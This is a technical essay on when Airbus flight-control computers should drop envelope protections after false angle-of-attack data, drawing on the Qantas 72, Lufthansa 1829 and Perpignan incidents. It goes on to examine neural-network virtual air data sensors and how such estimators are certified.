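Let p be the probability that a protection's input is false. Let U be the harm of flying without the protection when its input was in fact true. Let F be the extra harm of acting on a false input, compared with having no protection at all. The computers should drop the protection when:

pF > (1 − p)U

This is the same as dropping the protection when p exceeds U/(U + F). F counts only the extra harm of keeping it, because a false input removes the protection's benefit whether or not the computers drop it.

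Suppose, purely for illustration, that acting on a false angle of attack destroys one aircraft in 100, and that flying the rest of a flight without the protection destroys one in 10,000. The threshold is then 0.0001/0.0101, or about 1 percent. The computers should drop the protection even if they are 98 percent sure of its input. Other assumptions move the threshold a long way:

| Assumed situation | F | U | Drop the protection when p exceeds |
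|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Startled crew in a storm | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 | 17% |
| Pilot can override the protection | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 33% |

The computers also need a value for p. Suppose two angle-of-attack vanes agree and the third differs. If a single vane goes wrong on one flight in 100,000, and two freeze at nearly the same angle on one flight in 10 million, the two matching readings are wrong in about 1 percent of such disagreements. This is the threshold in the first row, so a small error in any of the four assumed numbers would reverse the decision.

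Real values are hard to find. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the report on the first of the three flights, records Airbus' estimate that two air data references (ADRs) would supply false angles of attack together less than once in a billion flight hours. Airbus based the estimate on the equipment makers' failure analyses, which are a poor guide to water freezing in two vanes at once. Two vanes froze together on A320-family aircraft in 2008 and again in 2014. At one event per billion hours, two events would take about two billion flight hours, far more than the family had flown.

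U is no easier to estimate, because flights that a protection saved rarely appear in accident statistics. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) describes an Air France A321 that slowed down on approach to Paris in July 2012 without its crew noticing, until the angle-of-attack protection triggered. BEA (2021) describes another approach, on which the nose rose to 30° and the angle of attack passed its 15° limit for one second and then fell.

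Airbus says that flight envelope protections have helped cut the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents by 90 percent compared with aircraft that are not fly-by-wire. The comparison is between older and newer aircraft, so better displays and training probably account for part of the difference. The value of the protections also depends on when they are lost. Reversion tends to happen in bad weather, with alarms sounding, and Air France 447 was close to a stall within a minute of reverting.

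### Qantas 72: spikes that passed the filter

For most measurements, the A330's flight control computers use the middle of three values, as they do for airspeed. Angle of attack needs different treatment because vane 1 is on the left side of the nose, while vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand vanes can be wrong by a similar amount and outvote the left one. On a test flight of the related A340 in December 1991, vanes 2 and 3 were briefly wrong and the computers rejected the correct ADR 1. Airbus redesigned the logic before the aircraft entered service:

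1. Use the average of vanes 1 and 2, and limit how fast that average can change.
2. If any vane differs from the median by more than a threshold for more than one second, reject its ADR for the rest of the flight.
3. As soon as vane 1 or 2 differs from the median by more than a threshold, hold the last good average for 1.2 seconds. Then take the next readings as they come and return to rule 1.

The flaw was in the last step, when the computers accepted one new average after 1.2 seconds without comparing the vanes or limiting the change. A lasting fault caused no trouble because rule 2 had removed the source by then, and a single short spike was also harmless. But a second spike present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ran out went straight into the control law.

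On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on a flight from Singapore to Perth when the unit containing ADR 1 began sending false values. The angle-of-attack vane was working, and the ATSB concluded that the unit's processor was probably labelling the value of one quantity as another. Two minutes later, the unit sent an angle-of-attack reading of 50.6° at a moment when the flight control computers did not reject it. They averaged it with the 2.3° from vane 2, got about 26°, and moved the elevator 10° nose-down to correct a nonexistent stall.

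The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but it had no effect for nearly two seconds. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, throwing almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The aircraft lost 690 feet before returning to its original altitude, and a weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

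The flight controls reverted to alternate law only then, because the computers had recorded faults in themselves. Nothing had identified the angle of attack as false. Each computer does its calculations twice, in separate channels that sample the inputs at slightly different times, and the channels had disagreed because they sampled the spikes at different moments.

An earlier reversion would have helped less than one might expect. The angle-of-attack protection supplied only 4° of the elevator movement. The other 6° came from a separate function that counters the A330's tendency to pitch up at high Mach number, and that function stays active in alternate law. A designer who wants the computers to stop acting on a suspect measurement has to find every function that uses it. (The size of the error mattered in an odd way, too. The computers leave normal law if the angle they are using exceeds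 30°, so a spike of 58° instead of 50.6° would have disabled the protection and produced a gentler dive.)

The ATSB classed the effect on this flight as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic" because the pitch-down was very unlikely to destroy the aircraft. Airbus had kept the risk small near the ground. Below 500 feet, the protection acts only after two seconds, by which time rule 2 has removed a faulty source. In simulations just above that height, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet after a false command. With one such event in 28 million flight hours, the design met its certification target. This reasoning fairly describes the danger to the aircraft, but it is less convincing about the danger to people walking around the cabin.

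Airbus first told crews to switch off a unit showing these symptoms. It then rewrote the software, removing the 1.2-second hold and adding a check that rejects a source whose readings oscillate. ATSB could not establish what had upset the unit, though a high-energy particle striking a chip was one possibility. A similar concern arose in November 2025, when EASA issued an emergency directive for the A320 family after Airbus found a weakness in the flight controls during high solar radiation. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) reports that the finding followed a brief uncommanded descent, understood to be by a JetBlue A320.

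### Lufthansa 1829: two frozen vanes against one

The 1991 redesign did not extend to the A320 family, which had its own logic and no 1.2-second hold. It remained open to two false vanes outvoting a correct one. The German accident investigator, BFU (2015), describes how that happened on 5 November 2014 to a Lufthansa A321 with 109 people on board:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:48 | The aircraft takes off from Bilbao in rain |
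| 07:56–07:57 | Vanes 1 and 2 freeze, at 4.2° and 4.6° |
| 08:03:52 | The copilot disconnects the autopilot near 31,000 ft, and the nose drops |
| 08:04:54 | The computers reject ADR 3, the only correct source |
| 08:05:20 | The aircraft is level at 27,000 ft, with the stick two thirds of the way back |
| 08:36 | The crew switches off ADR 3, sees no change, and switches it on again |
| 08:59 | The crew switches off ADR 2, and the protection ends |
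| 09:49 | The aircraft lands at its destination |

The protection activates at an angle of attack that Airbus calls alpha prot, which falls as the Mach number rises. The frozen readings stayed constant while the aircraft accelerated, so alpha prot fell below them. At Mach 0.675, alpha prot was 4.2° and the computers were using an angle of 4.5°. The threshold is one degree higher while the autopilot is on, so the protection did not activate until the copilot disconnected the autopilot.

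The captain had noticed the low-speed band on the display rising unusually fast, and the copilot had reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft gain speed. This is the right response to a real loss of speed, but here it raised the Mach number and lowered the limit further.

Once active, the protection created a feedback loop. The computers lowered the nose to reduce a measured angle that could not change. As the aircraft accelerated, the limit fell again, and the computers lowered the nose further. The copilot pulled the stick up to three quarters of the way back, but the descent still reached 4,000 feet per minute before the captain took over and pulled fully back.

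Full back stick worked because it commands a second, higher limit called alpha max, which was 5.8° at the start. That limit also falls as Mach number rises. Had it dropped below 4.5°, the computers would have kept lowering the nose whatever the pilots did with the stick.

Voting among the vanes failed in two stages. For the first minute, the three readings were too close together for the computers to detect a disagreement. The dive then reduced the true angle of attack, and when vane 3 correctly followed the change, the computers outvoted and rejected it. Technicians on the ground, whom the crew had contacted by text message, made the same mistake when they first suggested switching off ADR 3 if necessary. Only later did they realise that the other two vanes had probably frozen. Meanwhile, a pilot held the stick back for most of an hour.

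### Perpignan: a protection that could not work

Six years earlier, two vanes on an A320 had frozen at almost the same angles, 4.2° and 3.7°, with the opposite result. The accident, on 27 November 2008, killed all seven people on board. Two pilots from XL Airways Germany were checking the aircraft's systems before its return to Air New Zealand at the end of a lease. According to Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA investigation, workers had rinsed the aircraft with high-pressure water three days before the flight, probably without masking the vanes properly, and the water froze inside two of them at 32,000 feet.

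One item on the list was to slow down until the angle-of-attack protection activated. The Airbus manual calls for doing this at 10,000 feet or higher, and for a briefing on the speeds at which the protections should activate. The crew started at about 4,000 feet and didn't discuss those speeds. As the speed fell from 167 knots, the captain pulled the stick fully back and waited for the computers to stop the deceleration.

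At low speed alpha prot is far above 4°, so the frozen reading did not activate the protection, although the aircraft was in real danger. Activation would normally have stopped the automatic trim, which instead ran to its full nose-up position. On the Lufthansa aircraft, which was flying fast, the same frozen reading caused a false alarm.

The stall warning did sound, at 99 knots, because it responds to the highest valid reading and vane 3 was still free. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the stick forward. As the aircraft then rolled and pitched violently, the airspeeds diverged, the computers treated all three ADRs as failed, and the controls reverted to direct law. The automatic trim stopped working with the stabiliser still fully nose-up. The display showed a message to trim by hand, but the captain did not, and full forward stick could not overcome the combined effect of trim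 and thrust. The aircraft hit the sea 62 seconds after the first warning.

The inequality leaves out the harm that came from the captain's belief that the protection was working. A protection that does not activate on false data is counted as no worse than an absent one, so F appears to be zero. If the computers had dropped the protection when the vanes froze, amber crosses on the display would have marked it as lost, and the crew would have had no reason to test it.

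### Switching off two sources out of three

EASA responded to the Lufthansa incident within five weeks. EASA's *AD 2014-0266-E* (2014), an emergency directive of 9 December 2014 for the A320 family, added a procedure to the flight manual. EASA's *AD 2014-0267-E* (2014) did the same for the A330 and A340. The FAA's version for the A320 family, which covered 953 American aircraft, gives three signs of a false protection:

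- The nose keeps going down at a safe speed, and pulling back does not stop it.
- In steady, level flight, the red strip marking alpha max on the speed scale completely covers the strip marking alpha prot.
- The alpha prot strip jumps by more than 30 knots in a manoeuvre, with the autopilot on and the speed brakes in.

In each case the crew keeps one ADR on and turns off the other two. This puts the aircraft in alternate law, where the protection cannot act. The crew does not have to work out which vanes are frozen, a task that had taken the Lufthansa pilots and their technicians almost an hour. But the remaining ADR may be one of the bad ones. According to the procedure, the strip marking the stall warning speed may then be false, which could leave the crew without a reliable warning as well as without the protection.

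The last two signs are more useful than the first because they can appear before the aircraft dives. But to act on them, pilots have to recognise an unusual pattern on the speed scale and switch off two sources that no alert has identified as faulty.

Permanent remedies lowered p instead. According to the FAA, new software for the computers that move the elevators and ailerons, standard L97+, is better at detecting blocked vanes, including several at once. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015) required airlines to replace the susceptible vanes. EASA's *AD 2019-0309* (2019) then ordered airlines to delete the emergency procedure from the manuals of modified aircraft, because a crew might apply it wrongly and lose some control. This is consistent with the threshold, since a standing instruction to switch off a protection becomes the greater danger once false activations are rare enough.

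### The arguments on each side

The argument for dropping protections at the first sign of doubt is that they move the elevator in response to a false reading that a pilot could disregard on a display. The worst examples are the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which software acting on false data from one angle-of-attack sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Alternate law returns the decision to the pilot, who can look out of the window, compare instruments and judge what is plausible. On the Lufthansa flight, switching to alternate law solved the problem at once.

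One reply is that the computers cannot drop a protection until they detect a sign that it is faulty, and on that flight there was no such sign until the aircraft was already diving. Another is that most disagreements between vanes are harmless. With the assumed rates used earlier, a rule that dropped the protection whenever one vane differed would remove about a hundred working protections for every faulty one. Each removal would leave a surprised crew flying an aircraft that can stall, sometimes in a storm.

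The argument for keeping some protections is that doubt about one measurement is not a reason to doubt the others. The inequality applies to each protection separately, so a control law that drops several together will usually be wrong to drop at least one. On the A320 family, for example, losing both yaw dampers used to remove all the protections of normal law, even though the air data was still good. Airbus has since changed the software so that the aircraft still enters alternate law but keeps those protections, possibly in a weaker form.

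However, a crew may not know which protections remain, because the "PROT LOST" message does not list them. The Perpignan accident showed what can happen when pilots rely on a protection that is not there. Losing every protection at once is at least easy to remember. But this is mainly an objection to vague messages, and a display that listed the remaining protections would address it without removing any.

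### Designs between the two

A designer can avoid much of the dilemma by making either error less harmful. Letting the pilot override a protection reduces F, which raises the threshold in the table above from 1 percent to 33 percent. The Boeing 777 works this way, as do the weaker speed protections in some versions of Airbus's alternate law. However, a frightened pilot can also override a correct protection, and the pilot of Air France 447 held his stick fully back for half a minute.

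Allowing a reversion to be reversed reduces U, because the aircraft spends minutes without protection instead of hours. It does not help in the first minute, which is when Air France 447 got into trouble.

A better check on the measurement reduces the uncertainty about p. ATSB mentions comparing angle of attack with pitch. With the wings level and no vertical wind, the angle of attack is simply the pitch minus the angle at which the aircraft is climbing, and the inertial references can supply most of what this needs. Applied to the three flights, it gives:

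| Flight | Angle the computers used | What the pitch implies |
|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | 26° | About 2°, in level cruise |
| Lufthansa 1829, in the dive | 4.5° | About 2°, with the nose 3.5° down and a descent of 4,000 ft/min |
| Perpignan, at 99 knots | About 4° | Far more, with the nose 18.6° up |

At Perpignan, a true angle of attack of 4° would have meant a climb of about 2,500 feet per minute, which an airliner close to the stall at idle thrust cannot sustain. The Qantas and Perpignan errors were large enough for even a crude comparison to catch. The Lufthansa error of 2.5° is harder to catch because a 12-knot updraught changes the angle of attack by about 1.5° in cruise. A check tight enough to detect the error would need to average the readings for a while, and the aircraft would already be descending by then.

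Some of Airbus' newer functions replace a lost limit with an alert. In alternate and direct law, a voice now calls "BANK BANK" above 45°, and a red "STALL" message accompanies the spoken stall warning. A false alert does little damage, but alerts rely on the crew to respond. The bank alert would not have sounded on Air France 447, which never banked beyond 41°. The stall message would at least have given the pilots a visual warning. Keeping the autopilot engaged on the digital backup speed goes further than an alert because the crew flies less by hand without protections.

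Airbus addresses the dilemma most directly by limiting pitch in alternate law. The nose can rise no higher than a pitch angle called θmax while the pilot holds the stick back, and can stay no higher than a second angle, θprot, when the pilot releases it. Both limits vary with altitude, and the function works only with the flaps and slats retracted.

The pitch limit uses neither airspeed nor angle of attack. Gyroscopes in the inertial references measure pitch, and ice cannot reach them, so the pitch data are very unlikely to be wrong and there is little reason to drop the limit when the probes fail. The limit does use altitude, but a blocked pitot probe changes the measured altitude by only a few hundred feet.

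Limiting pitch attitude to a maximum, θmax, slows the loss of speed. Airbus does not give the values of θmax, but if it were 5° at 35,000 feet, an aircraft at a true airspeed of 461 knots and an angle of attack of 3° could climb at no more than 2°, or about 1,600 feet per minute. Air France 447 reached 6,900 feet per minute. If thrust were just enough for level flight, the limited aircraft would lose speed about a quarter as fast as one climbing at that rate, and its crew would have several times as long to notice.

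Limiting pitch does not limit the angle of attack. If the pilot keeps pulling and thrust is too low, the aircraft slows, stops climbing and starts to sink with its nose still 5° above the horizon. Once its flight path is 5° below the horizon, its angle of attack is 10°, enough to stall at cruising altitude. Airbus therefore describes the function as delaying a potential stall rather than preventing one. The function would also not help an aircraft that was already stalled, as Air France 447 was for most of its descent.

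The limit can be added with a software change that takes five hours or less on aircraft with suitable computers, and pilots can learn about it by self-study. In 2026, 20 percent of A320-family aircraft have it, but no A330s, the type that crashed in 2009, do. Airbus is developing a version for the A380.

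## Neural networks that estimate air data

Subtracting the climb angle from the pitch angle gives an estimate of the angle of attack. This simple check would have caught the false readings on Qantas 72 and at Perpignan. For more than a decade, engineers at the Politecnico di Torino have used the same subtraction as a first guess and trained a neural network to correct it.

A neural network that estimates air data is a virtual sensor. *Techniques for effective virtual sensor development and implementation* (Brandl, 2020), a Turin doctoral thesis, defines this as software that supplies a quantity without the physical sensor that would normally measure it. The inputs come from instruments already on the aircraft and include accelerations, rotation rates, pitch and bank, and sometimes control positions or pitot probe pressure. The outputs are usually angle of attack and sideslip, the sideways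 angle between the nose and the oncoming air. Some networks also estimate airspeed.

To train such a network, engineers fly an aircraft with accurate vanes on a boom, away from the fuselage. A computer feeds the recorded inputs to the network, compares each output with the vane reading, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference. These numbers then stay fixed in service. Training data can also come from a flight simulator, where the true angle is known exactly.

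### From the simulator to an ultralight

The Turin estimate of angle of attack is a sum:

α = (θ − γ) + Δα

Here θ is pitch, γ is the climb angle, and Δα is the network's correction. Lerro, Battipede and colleagues (2020), in *Aerodynamic Angle Estimation*, calculated Δα from seven inputs: impact pressure (the pressure rise sensed by the pitot probe), its rate of change, forward and vertical acceleration, pitch, pitch rate, and the first guess. Each of the network's 13 neurons adds up the inputs using its own weights and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve. A weighted sum of the 13 results gives the correction. The network has only about 120 adjustable numbers. A second network of the same size estimates sideslip.

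The team trained one pair of networks on a simulated DHC-2 Beaver, a small propeller aircraft, and another on flights of a real two-seat ultralight, the G70. The ultralight's pilot flew repeated climbs and glides, slow exchanges of height for speed, combined yawing and rolling oscillations, and steady sideslips. The recordings came to about 87 minutes. On flights kept out of the training, the errors were:

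| | Simulated Beaver | Real G70 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack, average error of the first guess | up to 0.4° | 3.8° to 4.3° |
| Angle of attack, average error after correction | up to 0.04° | 0.04° to 0.5° |
| Angle of attack, standard deviation after correction | up to 0.14° | 0.6° to 0.9° |
| Sideslip, standard deviation after correction | up to 0.16° | 1.8° to 2.6° |

The network removed most of the 4° average error on the real aircraft. Much of that error was probably a fixed offset, caused by how the instruments were mounted or how the wing deflected the air near the boom, so subtracting 4° would have worked nearly as well. The network also cut the standard deviation of the angle-of-attack error, which had been between 1.3° and 1.8°, by about half, and this is better evidence that it works.

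The errors grew in real flight for several reasons. The piston engine shook the sensors, and the propeller's wake disturbed the air at the booms. The instruments recorded at different rates, between 2 and 50 times a second, and with varying delays, so the team had to interpolate all the signals onto a common clock. The vane used to measure the true angle had its own errors, which the network partly learned and which also increased its measured error in the tests. One test flight included impact pressures outside the range of the training data. The comparison also involves two different aircraft and two sets of manoeuvres, so it shows only roughly how much accuracy was lost with real data.

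### Too many manoeuvres, too little steady flight

The same group then found that its network was worst in steady level flight, where airliners spend most of their time. The network was trained on recordings of test pilots flying manoeuvres, with roughly one steady moment for every 100,000 others. Because training minimises the total error, the steady moments had little effect on the network. Its estimate was wrong by 1.03° on average across a series of steady conditions that the engineers calculated from the aircraft's known lift and weight.

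In *A Data-Driven Approach to Identify Flight Test Data*, Lerro, Brandl and colleagues (2020) cut the training data from 511,103 records to 13,248 by discarding near-duplicates, using tolerances such as 1° of pitch and 15 pascals of impact pressure. They then fitted a lift curve to short stretches of nearly steady flight and used it to add 200 artificial steady records.

The retrained network did slightly worse on the flights it had learned from and better on the three it had not. The table gives the error that about 95 percent of the records stayed within, and the largest error:

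| Test flight | 95% of errors, before | 95% of errors, after | Largest, before | Largest, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.99° | 1.51° | 5.43° | 3.63° |
| Second | 1.28° | 1.10° | 4.00° | 3.33° |
| Third | 2.43° | 1.48° | 5.19° | 4.02° |

The average error in steady flight fell to 0.41° and the largest to 0.69°. MIDAS, a European project to build a certifiable air data system around the Turin method, set targets of 1.5° for 95 percent of errors in manoeuvres and 0.5° for the largest error in steady flight. The network met the target for manoeuvres on the second and third test flights and missed it by 0.01° on the first. It missed the target for steady flight.

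### MIDAS and the vertical wind

For MIDAS, the team trained a larger network of 24 neurons on data from a simulator built by the aircraft maker Piaggio. It used true airspeed instead of impact pressure, and added the positions of the control surfaces and the throttle. In *Effects of the Wind Field on the Synthetic Measurement*, Brandl and Battipede (2020) trained it only in still air, then tested it in simulated wind.

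Horizontal wind had little effect on the errors, but vertical wind above 2 metres per second increased their size and spread. This happened because the system's first guess uses a climb angle calculated from vertical speed relative to the ground, whereas the wing responds to motion relative to the air. At a flight speed of 100 metres per second, a vertical wind of 2 metres per second shifts the guess by 1.1°, and the strongest wind in the tests, 15 metres per second, shifts it by almost 9°.

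This failure is hard to catch automatically because the network's inputs stayed within their training range despite the wind, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would have passed them. Brandl and Battipede removed the first guess from the inputs and retrained the network to estimate the whole angle. The new version was much less sensitive to wind, but in still air it was about as inaccurate as the old one was in the strongest wind.

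The project finished in April 2022. According to CORDIS's *Modular and Integrated Digital Probe for SAT Aircraft Air Data System*, it produced a prototype that combines a pitot-static probe and a temperature probe with neural networks that estimate both flow angles. The prototype underwent bench and environmental tests. The system weighs 38 percent less than a comparable conventional one. Brandl notes that most virtual sensors of the past 50 years had not passed level 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, and partly blames the lack of an agreed way to state their uncertainty.

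### When the pitot probe feeds the virtual sensor

MIDAS replaces the vanes and keeps the pitot probe. It would have been useful on Lufthansa 1829, where two vanes froze but the pitot probes worked. An independent estimate could have supported the one correct vane, although a vane error of 2.5° would have stood out only moderately from the network's own errors. Ice in the pitot probes, however, corrupts the estimate as well.

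Brandl and Battipede's formula calculates the climb angle as the arctangent of vertical speed divided by true airspeed, so a wrong airspeed can cause a large error. An aircraft climbing at 6,900 feet per minute, the peak rate on Air France 447, at a true airspeed of 461 knots has a climb angle of 8.4°. If icing lowers the measured true airspeed to 182 knots, as in BEA's example, the formula gives 20.5°. The first estimate of the angle of attack is then 12° too low, and the network corrects it by only a few degrees, so a crew approaching a stall would see an angle that looked safe.

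An estimator that works from lift has the same weakness. Rovelli, Brandl and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Air Data System Architecture*, describe one that the manufacturer Leonardo flew on a military-style trainer in 2023. It rearranges the lift equation to give angle of attack:

α = (nW/(qc·S) − CL0)/CLα

Here qc is impact pressure, CL0 is the lift coefficient at zero angle of attack, and CLα is the increase in lift coefficient per degree of angle of attack. The formula reverses the Airbus digital backup speed calculation. For the A320-sized aircraft used earlier to illustrate that calculation, if measured airspeed in cruise is 10 percent too low, the formula gives an angle about 1.1° too high. If trapped pressure makes the airspeed 10 percent too high, the angle is about 0.8° too low.

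Leonardo avoids most of the danger by using the estimate only to check the aircraft's single angle-of-attack probe, and the pilot never sees it. If the estimate and the probe disagree, the computers stop using angle of attack to correct the static pressure and use Mach number alone.

### Solving the equations of motion

A second family of estimators does without a model of the wing. Lerro and de Pasquale (2023), in *Assessment of global and local neural network's performance for model-free estimation*, explain one called ASSE. Its principle is that an acceleration changes an aircraft's speed only to the extent that it points along the direction of travel:

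1. Measure the true airspeed and how fast it is changing.
2. Measure the acceleration along the aircraft's three axes and remove gravity.
3. Do this at three moments, 10 milliseconds apart, and use the gyroscopes and accelerometers to relate the earlier moments to the present one.
4. Find the angle of attack and sideslip for which the measured accelerations account for the measured changes in speed.

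These equations contain no weight, wing area or lift curve, so in principle one version suits any aircraft. A network trained on a particular aircraft, by contrast, needs new training for each type and each change in configuration. (ASSE can use a neural network too, but only to solve the equations when the inputs are noisy.)

ASSE needs acceleration, because in steady flight nothing changes and every direction of travel fits the data equally well. Lerro and de Pasquale therefore trust the angle of attack only while vertical acceleration exceeds 0.5 metres per second squared, about 0.05 g. They also assume that the wind stays constant between measurements. Lerro, Gili and Pisani (2022), in *Verification in Relevant Environment of a Physics-Based Synthetic Sensor*, report a largest angle-of-attack error of 3.02° for a demonstrator of the method. The largest sideslip error was 2.52° with all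 their exclusion criteria applied and 5.80° with looser ones.

ASSE could hardly monitor a long cruise, and it takes its airspeed from a pitot probe, so it doesn't escape the shared failure either.

### Estimates without any probe

*Robust Synthetic Air Data Estimation via Kalman-Aided Deep Learning Approach* (Bang, Lerro and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete answer to that problem so far. Its network estimates airspeed, angle of attack and sideslip together, without using data from a pitot probe or a vane. Its 11 inputs are pitch and bank, three accelerations, three rotation rates, and the positions of the elevator, ailerons and rudder. One part of the network picks up changes within the last second or so, another follows the slower trend, and the network learns how to weight the two.

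The team trained it on one flight of the G70, lasting a little over an hour, and tested it on three others. These are the root-mean-square errors, a typical size of error that gives extra weight to large ones:

| Test flight | Airspeed | Angle of attack | Sideslip |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4 m/s | 0.9° | 1.5° |
| Second | 1.1 m/s | 0.8° | 1.2° |
| Third | 1.7 m/s | 1.2° | 2.0° |

A Kalman filter then checks the network's estimate against its own prediction of the next airspeed and angles, which it calculates from the accelerometers and the equations of motion. If the two differ by more than normal scatter would explain, the filter discards the estimate and uses its own prediction. When Bang and colleagues added random errors for 50 seconds and delayed the estimates for a later stretch, the filter reduced the overall error by 5 percent for airspeed, 9 percent for angle of attack and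 2 percent for sideslip.

Those gains are small, and the injected faults were the kind a filter handles well. A slowly growing network error would make the filter's estimate drift too, much as a slow shared drift gets past the A330's voting rules. The team has not tested the system at high angles of attack or above 30 metres per second (58 knots).

Other groups are trying different inputs and training data. Karali, Uzun and colleagues, in *Data-driven Synthetic Air Data Estimation System Development for a Fighter Aircraft*, had earlier used an F-16 simulator to train a network that needs no vane or pitot pressure measurements. Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Enabled Synthetic Air Data System*, start with real flight data and add simulated data only for the parts of the flight envelope that the flights missed. For drones, *Airspeed estimation for UAVs using only propeller feedback*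 (2025) proposes a method that uses the propeller's power and rotation rate and needs no model of the aircraft.

In *Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements* (2026), Smith, Swift and colleagues put vibration sensors on the inside of the skin, where ice cannot block them. Turbulent air shakes the skin in a pattern that depends on speed and angle of attack. In 16 wind tunnel runs at around 1,080 metres per second, their network's average errors were 0.2 percent in speed and 0.44° in angle of attack. They tested the network on the middle portion of the same runs that supplied its training data, which is a much easier test than a new run.

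### Networks that only look for the fault

A third family of networks classifies sensors as healthy or faulty instead of estimating air data, and leaves other systems to find a replacement value. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Fault Detection and Classification of Aerospace Sensors*, arranged 15 flight quantities at 31 successive moments as a small grey image, in which a faulty sensor showed up as an abnormal patch. They enlarged the image and retrained a network built to recognise photographs. It classified 98.9 percent of cases correctly across four aircraft, in 26 milliseconds per case. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Augmented Imagefication*, reached 98.7 percent for air data faults on a computer small enough to carry on board.

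Both compare air data with inertial data, so in principle they can detect three airspeeds that agree but are wrong. An accuracy near 99 percent is still too low to act on alone. Suppose the network examined consecutive 30-second records and raised a false alarm on 0.5 percent of the healthy ones. A four-hour flight has 480 such records, so the crew would get two or three false alarms per flight. Real failures of several probes are far rarer. If each alarm removed the envelope protections, the detector would do more harm than the failures it is meant to detect.

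### Against the lift-based formula

The estimators differ most in what they depend on:

| Estimator | What it estimates | Pitot probe | Vanes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus digital backup speed | Airspeed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leonardo's formula | Angle of attack | Yes | No | Yes |
| Turin and MIDAS networks | Angle of attack, sideslip | Yes | No | Not an input |
| ASSE | Angle of attack, sideslip | Yes | No | No |
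| Bang and colleagues | All three | No | No | Not an input |

Airbus states that its backup speed is accurate to ±15 knots, about 6 percent of the airspeed in the cruise example and 11 percent on approach. Bang and colleagues' root-mean-square errors of 1.1 to 1.7 metres per second are 4 to 6 percent of the ultralight's top tested speed. These percentages are broadly similar, but root-mean-square error reflects the typical error, and the worst errors are larger.

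A network's estimate of angle of attack could also replace the vane measurement in the lift-based formula. This would work tolerably on approach, where an error of 1.5° in the angle makes the airspeed wrong by about 6 knots. In cruise, the same 1.5° error makes the airspeed wrong by roughly 30 knots and uses up the whole margin to the A330's stall warning. An airliner's smoother ride and better instruments might allow a more accurate network, but the Turin results come from an ultralight.

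A network's airspeed estimate can depend on weight even when weight is not an input. In steady flight, Bang and colleagues' network has to estimate airspeed mainly from pitch and elevator position. These indicate the angle of attack, which determines speed only for a given weight. The G70 weighs at most 472.5 kilograms. If it flew with an 80-kilogram passenger during training and without one later, its speed at the same angle of attack would be about 9 percent lower, or 2.7 metres per second lower at 30 metres per second. This difference is larger than any of the errors in the table, and it could not be detected from the inputs.

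An airliner's network would therefore need weight as an input, as the lift-based formula does. Airlines normally calculate it by adding the weights of the empty aircraft, fuel, cargo, passengers and crew, according to *Data-driven Method for Estimating Aircraft Mass from Quick Access Recorder* (2020). Small errors in that sum hardly change the lift-based speed, so they are a minor weakness in both methods, provided the network receives the weight.

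Ice on the wing affects both the backup speed calculated from the lift equation and the network's estimate, because it changes the lift produced at each angle of attack. If ice reduced lift by 10 percent at a given angle, the backup speed would be about 5 percent too low. An engineer can predict this error from the equation. A network trained on data from a clean wing has learned the same relation between lift and angle implicitly, and its error could go in either direction. ASSE would be unaffected because its equations contain no lift curve.

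In a stall, the lift-based methods can give a dangerously low angle of attack. Many lift coefficients occur at two angles, one before the stall and one after it, and a formula that assumes a straight lift curve, as Leonardo's does, always returns the smaller one. Leonardo's version also can't be used with the flaps extended, because the flap signal is not reliable enough to select a different curve.

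Test pilots gather little data for training the networks at combinations of large angle of attack and large sideslip. Brandl shows that flight data typically form a cross on a chart of the two angles, because pilots vary one at a time. The corners of the chart stay empty, although an aircraft that drops a wing in a stall may go there. Brandl and Battipede warn that nothing can be said about the network's response outside its training range. Brandl and Battipede (2021) later proposed choosing the training manoeuvres by repeatedly leaving some out and testing on them. This helps to select among manoeuvres already flown or simulated, but it can't supply the missing ones.

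For a deep stall, simple geometry may be safer than either method. Just before impact, Air France 447 was descending about as fast as it was moving forward, so, ignoring wind, its path was about 45° below the horizon. Its nose was above the horizon, so its angle of attack was above 45°. This estimate needs only pitch, ground speed and vertical speed, and an error of several degrees from wind would not have changed the conclusion.

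## Certifying a learned air data estimator

Bang and colleagues' network can estimate an ultralight's airspeed to within one or two metres per second without a pitot probe. Before an airliner could use a similar network, the manufacturer would have to show an aviation authority how much harm a wrong estimate could do and why wrong estimates would be rare enough.

### How bad and how often

Authorities grade each possible failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and they require failures with worse effects to be rarer. *Safety Analysis of a Certifiable Air Data System Based on Synthetic Sensors* applies this scale to MIDAS, the European system that replaces the angle-of-attack vane with a neural network. The numerical limits below are the customary ones for large aircraft. The letters are assurance levels, which set how rigorously developers must design and check the software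 or electronics.

| Effect | What it means | Permitted likelihood | Limit per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or higher workload | Remote | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | The crew may be unable to do its job accurately or completely | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million | B |
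| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion | A |

For each measurement, the MIDAS analysis separates losses that trigger an alert from silent ones, in which the crew or the autopilot goes on using bad data:

| Measurement lost | In flight, silent | In flight, with an alert | Take-off run, silent | Take-off run, with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
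| Static or dynamic pressure | Catastrophic | Hazardous | Catastrophic | No effect |
| Angle of attack | Catastrophic, or hazardous if a pilot is flying | Hazardous; major on landing | Catastrophic | No effect |
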